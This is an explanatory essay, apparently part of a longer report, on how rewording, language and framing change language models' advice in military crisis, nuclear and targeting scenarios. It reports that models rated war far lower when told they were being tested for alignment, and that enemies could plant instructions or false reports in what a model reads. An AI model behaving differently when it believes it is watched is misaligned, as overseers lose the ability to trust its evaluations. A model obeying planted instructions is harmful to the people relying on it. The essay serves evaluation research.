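The civilian evidence gives good reason to expect that wording will also change a military model's judgments in close cases, but it can't show how often they will change or in which direction. If the order of the evidence or a colleague's remark can change a triage level or a guilt rating, it may also change a model's judgment of whether an aircraft is a threat, whether a building is a lawful target or whether a strike would harm too many civilians. Direct tests on military questions partly support this inference. They show that models' answers often vary between runs, but few isolate the effect of wording.

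Militaries already use AI to support such decisions. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the US military's Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources to help identify targets. It cites a report that Maven got information to commanders within minutes during the 2026 war against Iran, instead of the hours or days this used to take. One strike in that war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir, the company behind Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. None of these alleged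 causes involves a change of wording, so the strike is not evidence about framing.

### Rewording a crisis briefing

In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to advise the US president in a crisis over Taiwan. The models wrote their advice freely instead of choosing from a list. Software then scored how much each pair of answers differed in meaning, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. To calibrate the scores, the researchers edited ordinary answers. The average score was 0.08 when they swapped in synonyms, 0.17 when they restructured the text and 0.37 when they changed its meaning. They treated a score of 0.25 or more as a sign of a real difference in meaning.

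At temperature 1, all five models exceeded that threshold when they answered the same briefing 20 times. The threshold is probably too low, because the edited texts kept much of the original wording, while separately written plans can recommend the same thing in quite different words. One pair of GPT-4 answers scored 0.73, although both recommended diplomacy through the United Nations and stronger defences for the same naval task force. But the two plans did differ in ways that could matter, as only one authorised sailors to use flares and sound cannons against the other side's maritime militia.

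The team also reworded the briefing in 20 ways that kept its meaning, and set the temperature to 0. The answers differed about as much as answers to an unchanged briefing did at a temperature of 0.2, and GPT-4's answers differed less than that. The paper's abstract gives rewording a larger role than this result supports. The answers differed more when the team changed the crisis, the model's role or the country it advised, but those changes may justify different advice.

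### The same nuclear question five times

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested newer models on a much larger scale. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about how far a nuclear-armed state should escalate a crisis. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered every version of each scenario five times at temperature 1, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend not escalating, or they could recommend threatening or using conventional or nuclear force.

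Models gave the same answer in all five runs on 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini. Requiring all five answers to match is a strict standard, but the published counts imply that even two of the five picked at random differed about a third of the time. On 24% of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. The researchers reshuffled the options before every run, so some of this variation may come from the order of the options. The effect of order is probably small, because each position in the list received between 17% and 23% of the answers.

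The researchers also added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The share of nuclear answers rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7, but did not change significantly for the other five models. A threat to a state's survival is relevant to the decision, so this is only partly a test of framing.

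The country being advised mattered more, with models choosing nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this gap may be justified, because states have different nuclear doctrines and the models' explanations sometimes cited them. An earlier test of older models, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), found that they often recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. Differences between countries in one test may not appear in another, as with differences by patient sex.

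### One added sentence, or another language

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a fictional country in the last round of a strategy game. Only that country has nuclear weapons, and launching them guarantees victory. The prompt doesn't mention civilians or ethics. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch, with 30 runs in each cell.

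| Position of the model's country | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing | 97% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Level | 93% | 17% | 90% | 97% |
| Winning | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |

The fall from 93% to 17% is hard to explain as a small shift in a nearly balanced decision. If using Japanese had lowered the score for launching by the same amount in both cases, the 97% rate would have fallen to about 33%, but it fell only to 90%. This calculation is rough because thirty runs are too few to measure rates near 100% precisely. Claude's explanations in Japanese mentioned moral costs more often, and those costs may have mattered more when the country didn't need to strike.

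Touchent also added an instruction to the winning country's English prompt, specifying which language to reason in. Claude launched in 40% of runs without the instruction, 93% when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Telling Claude to reason in English more than doubled the launch rate, even though the facts were the same and the instruction had nothing to do with the decision. But the prompt presented the task as an academic game that the country's leaders expected to win, so the rates are weak evidence of what Claude would advise in a war. Five of the other models launched in at least two thirds of runs in every language and scenario.

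A seemingly irrelevant sentence also had a large effect in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026). Twenty current models rated their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100, given high or low values for five factors such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims. Adding "You are tested for alignment with human values" cut the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3 and lowered it in every model. Without the sentence, the chance of success influenced the ratings most in 17 of the 20 models, but with it, the number of civilian victims was the most influential factor in 12.

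The sentence hints at which values the model should apply, even though it adds no facts about the war. The study also had no control sentence, so adding any official-sounding line might have had an effect. Anyone testing a military system should still avoid telling the model the purpose of the test, because the model may then seem more cautious than it would be in use.

The choice of model can matter as much as the wording. *The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025), an earlier study of the same kind, found that average support for an invasion ranged from 2.1 out of 100 for GPT-4o to 39.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) found that the model was the main predictor of legally and morally risky targeting, while differences between regions were rarely significant.

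### Are medicine and law really better studied?

Language models' decisions in medicine and law are better studied than their military decisions in some ways, but not clearly in the amount of data. Jensen and colleagues say there are few evaluations of nuclear decisions, yet their own test collected more answers than the rheumatology study did. The civilian studies have better benchmarks for the models' answers, such as hospital records, court judgments and the answers of doctors and judges. The nuclear scenarios have no correct answers, and no people have answered them.

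Civilian researchers have also run many more paired cases that change a single irrelevant detail. Among the military tests described here, only the one by Shrivastava and colleagues reworded a whole briefing while keeping its meaning, and newer models have since replaced all those it tested. Researchers could easily run more military tests of this kind, because a paired-case test doesn't need a correct answer. For example, they could swap the order of two intelligence reports and count how often the model's assessment changes.

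### What carries over

Like referral notes, intelligence files are written by several people and mix observations with opinions. An analyst's comment that a radar signal is "probably nothing" could affect a model much as a dismissive referral did. The nuclear benchmark can't show whether it would, because Jensen and colleagues included a local official's opinion in every arms-control and proliferation prompt, with no version without one for comparison.

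Military planners often give a commander a few courses of action to choose from. A fixed list can leave out the best answer, as it did for the ketoacidosis patient who needed same-day care. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of the nuclear prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers and 14 of 24 arms-control answers. In all 14 of those arms-control answers, they proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

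Emergency rooms and battlefields both involve time pressure, but a deadline in a prompt can change a model's decision either as a relevant fact or through framing. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises, with escalation measured on a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2's median peak escalation was 175 (nuclear posturing) in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. This is not clear evidence of a framing effect, because a player about to lose has a reason to act before time runs out. The deadlines also belonged to particular scenarios, and GPT-5.2 played only a few games of each kind.

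A real shortage of time also limits how long a model can reason and how long a person has to check its answer. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had nine models plan operations in 136 scenarios based on real conflicts. Turning on reasoning raised legal compliance by 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points in the five models that had a reasoning mode. A system that had to answer within seconds might lose that gain.

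### What differs

Patients make typing errors by accident, but an enemy can choose some of what a military model reads. A low average flip rate is therefore little reassurance, because the enemy can try many wordings and use the few that change the model's decision. This would be much easier with a copy of the model. An enemy could also plant instructions in a document, and most models followed such an instruction in the mortgage test.

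An enemy can also mislead a model by acting in ways that don't reflect what it will do later. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 mostly held back for 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear campaign on the next. Gemini 3 Flash had cited the earlier pattern in predicting a conventional attack for that turn. False reports can mislead a model too. When Li and colleagues replaced 40% of the tactical details with conflicting reports, Claude Opus 4.6's score for decision quality fell from 0.84 to 0.48, while removing 40% of the text lowered it only to 0.74. Such deception changes the evidence as well as the wording, and it can also fool people.

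Attacks are also much rarer than medical emergencies, which makes false alarms more important. If a share $h$ of cases is hostile, and a model raises the alarm for a share $d$ of hostile cases and a share $a$ of harmless ones, then

$$P(\text{hostile}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{hd}{hd+(1-h)a}$$

Suppose one aircraft in 1,000 is hostile, and the model detects 99% of hostile aircraft but also raises false alarms for 1% of the others. About 9% of its alarms are then correct. If alarming language in the reports raises the false-alarm rate to 2%, only about 5% are correct. In a hospital where one patient in ten has an emergency, the same change lowers the share of correct alarms only from 92% to 85%.

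Hospitals can often find out whether a patient they sent home was seriously ill, but a military may never learn whether a vehicle it left alone was a threat or whether the people it killed were fighters.

Secrecy prevents outside researchers from testing the systems that militaries use, and special training could make those systems steadier or less steady than public models. For example, training a model on reworded intelligence reports might make it steadier. But a model may have to be compressed to fit on a small device in the field, and compressing Llama 3.2 3B to a 4-bit number format cut its legal compliance from 31% to 7.5% in the test by Li and colleagues.

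### Rules of engagement and proportionality

Rules of engagement are orders that define when and how soldiers may use force. Some set conditions that a model can check. For example, a rule might allow a ship to fire only if an aircraft has ignored two radio warnings and come within 20 kilometres. The mortgage results suggest that a capable model would apply such a rule consistently even if the report contained an emotional story. The remaining risks are wrong facts, complicated exceptions and planted instructions.

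Proportionality in the law of armed conflict is a standard with no numerical threshold. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) states in a sample question that an attack may proceed only if the expected incidental harm to civilians is not excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage, and if the attacker takes feasible precautions. Some cases are clear, such as destroying a full apartment block to kill one sentry, and a model should judge those consistently. The civilian findings suggest that models will be less consistent in close cases, where the order of the reports, a preliminary assessment, a senior officer's opinion or the recorded approval of similar strikes could each change the answer.

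Many rules of engagement also call for judgment. Soldiers may have to decide whether someone has shown "hostile intent", which can be as uncertain as whether harm would be excessive. A military therefore can't assume that a model will apply its instructions consistently just because they are called rules.

Knowing the standard is also different from applying it. The best of 21 models averaged 95.4% on the 519 multiple-choice questions in *ARMOR 2025*. The sample question on proportionality describes 15 expected civilian casualties and a "significant" military advantage, but asks only which legal constraint applies, so a model can answer correctly without deciding whether 15 is too many. Even strong models scored lower on moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees.

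The *WARBENCH* study required models to apply the law, and disproportionate force made up 38% of the violations, more than any other kind. A smaller test in the same study suggests that a legal checklist could be a partial remedy. Five models judged whether plans for 27 scenarios were lawful, and they agreed with human experts 88.9% of the time with a checklist written by military lawyers and 71.1% without one. The checklist may have helped partly because it already contained the lawyers' view of how to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. The test measured accuracy, so researchers would still need to reword the plans to find out whether the checklist also makes models more consistent.

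### A commander who reads only the summary

A commander may see only a model's summary of the reports. An irrelevant detail can then influence the decision by changing what the summary includes or how certain it sounds, even if it doesn't change any recommendation. If "two men, possibly armed" became "two armed men", the commander couldn't detect the change without reading the original report. Officers who read the same summary would share the mistake. One check is to have the model summarise the same reports twice, with the reports arranged differently each time, and send any important differences between the summaries to an analyst.

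Human review works better when the reviewer can see the evidence. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy. The cadets received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could then change their answers. The researchers compared them to 702 members of the public of similar age and education who did the same task.

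Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of the easier trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. Those figures include trials in which the advice was correct; when it was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18% after adjustment for differences between the groups. The public had been right in only 52% of practice trials, about the same as guessing, so relying on advice was more reasonable for them than for the cadets, who had been right in 77%. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. But this comparison left out the harder trials, in which participants, much like a commander with only a summary, could not check the advice themselves.

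Framing sways people too, so a model's sensitivity to wording is not enough reason to prefer a soldier's judgment. In the Polish criminal cases, the order of the evidence affected human guilt ratings more than GPT-5.2's. A study that gives people and models identical prompts can show which group escalates more, but not whose decisions change when the same facts are worded differently. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), for example, used this design with business students and six models in four crisis simulations.

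Researchers could compare the consistency of officers and models by giving both the same pairs of reports, along with some positive controls. The test should also include officers who see only the model's summaries, which is closer to how a military would use such a system. Testing officers and models separately wouldn't show whether the officers correct the model's errors or pass them on.
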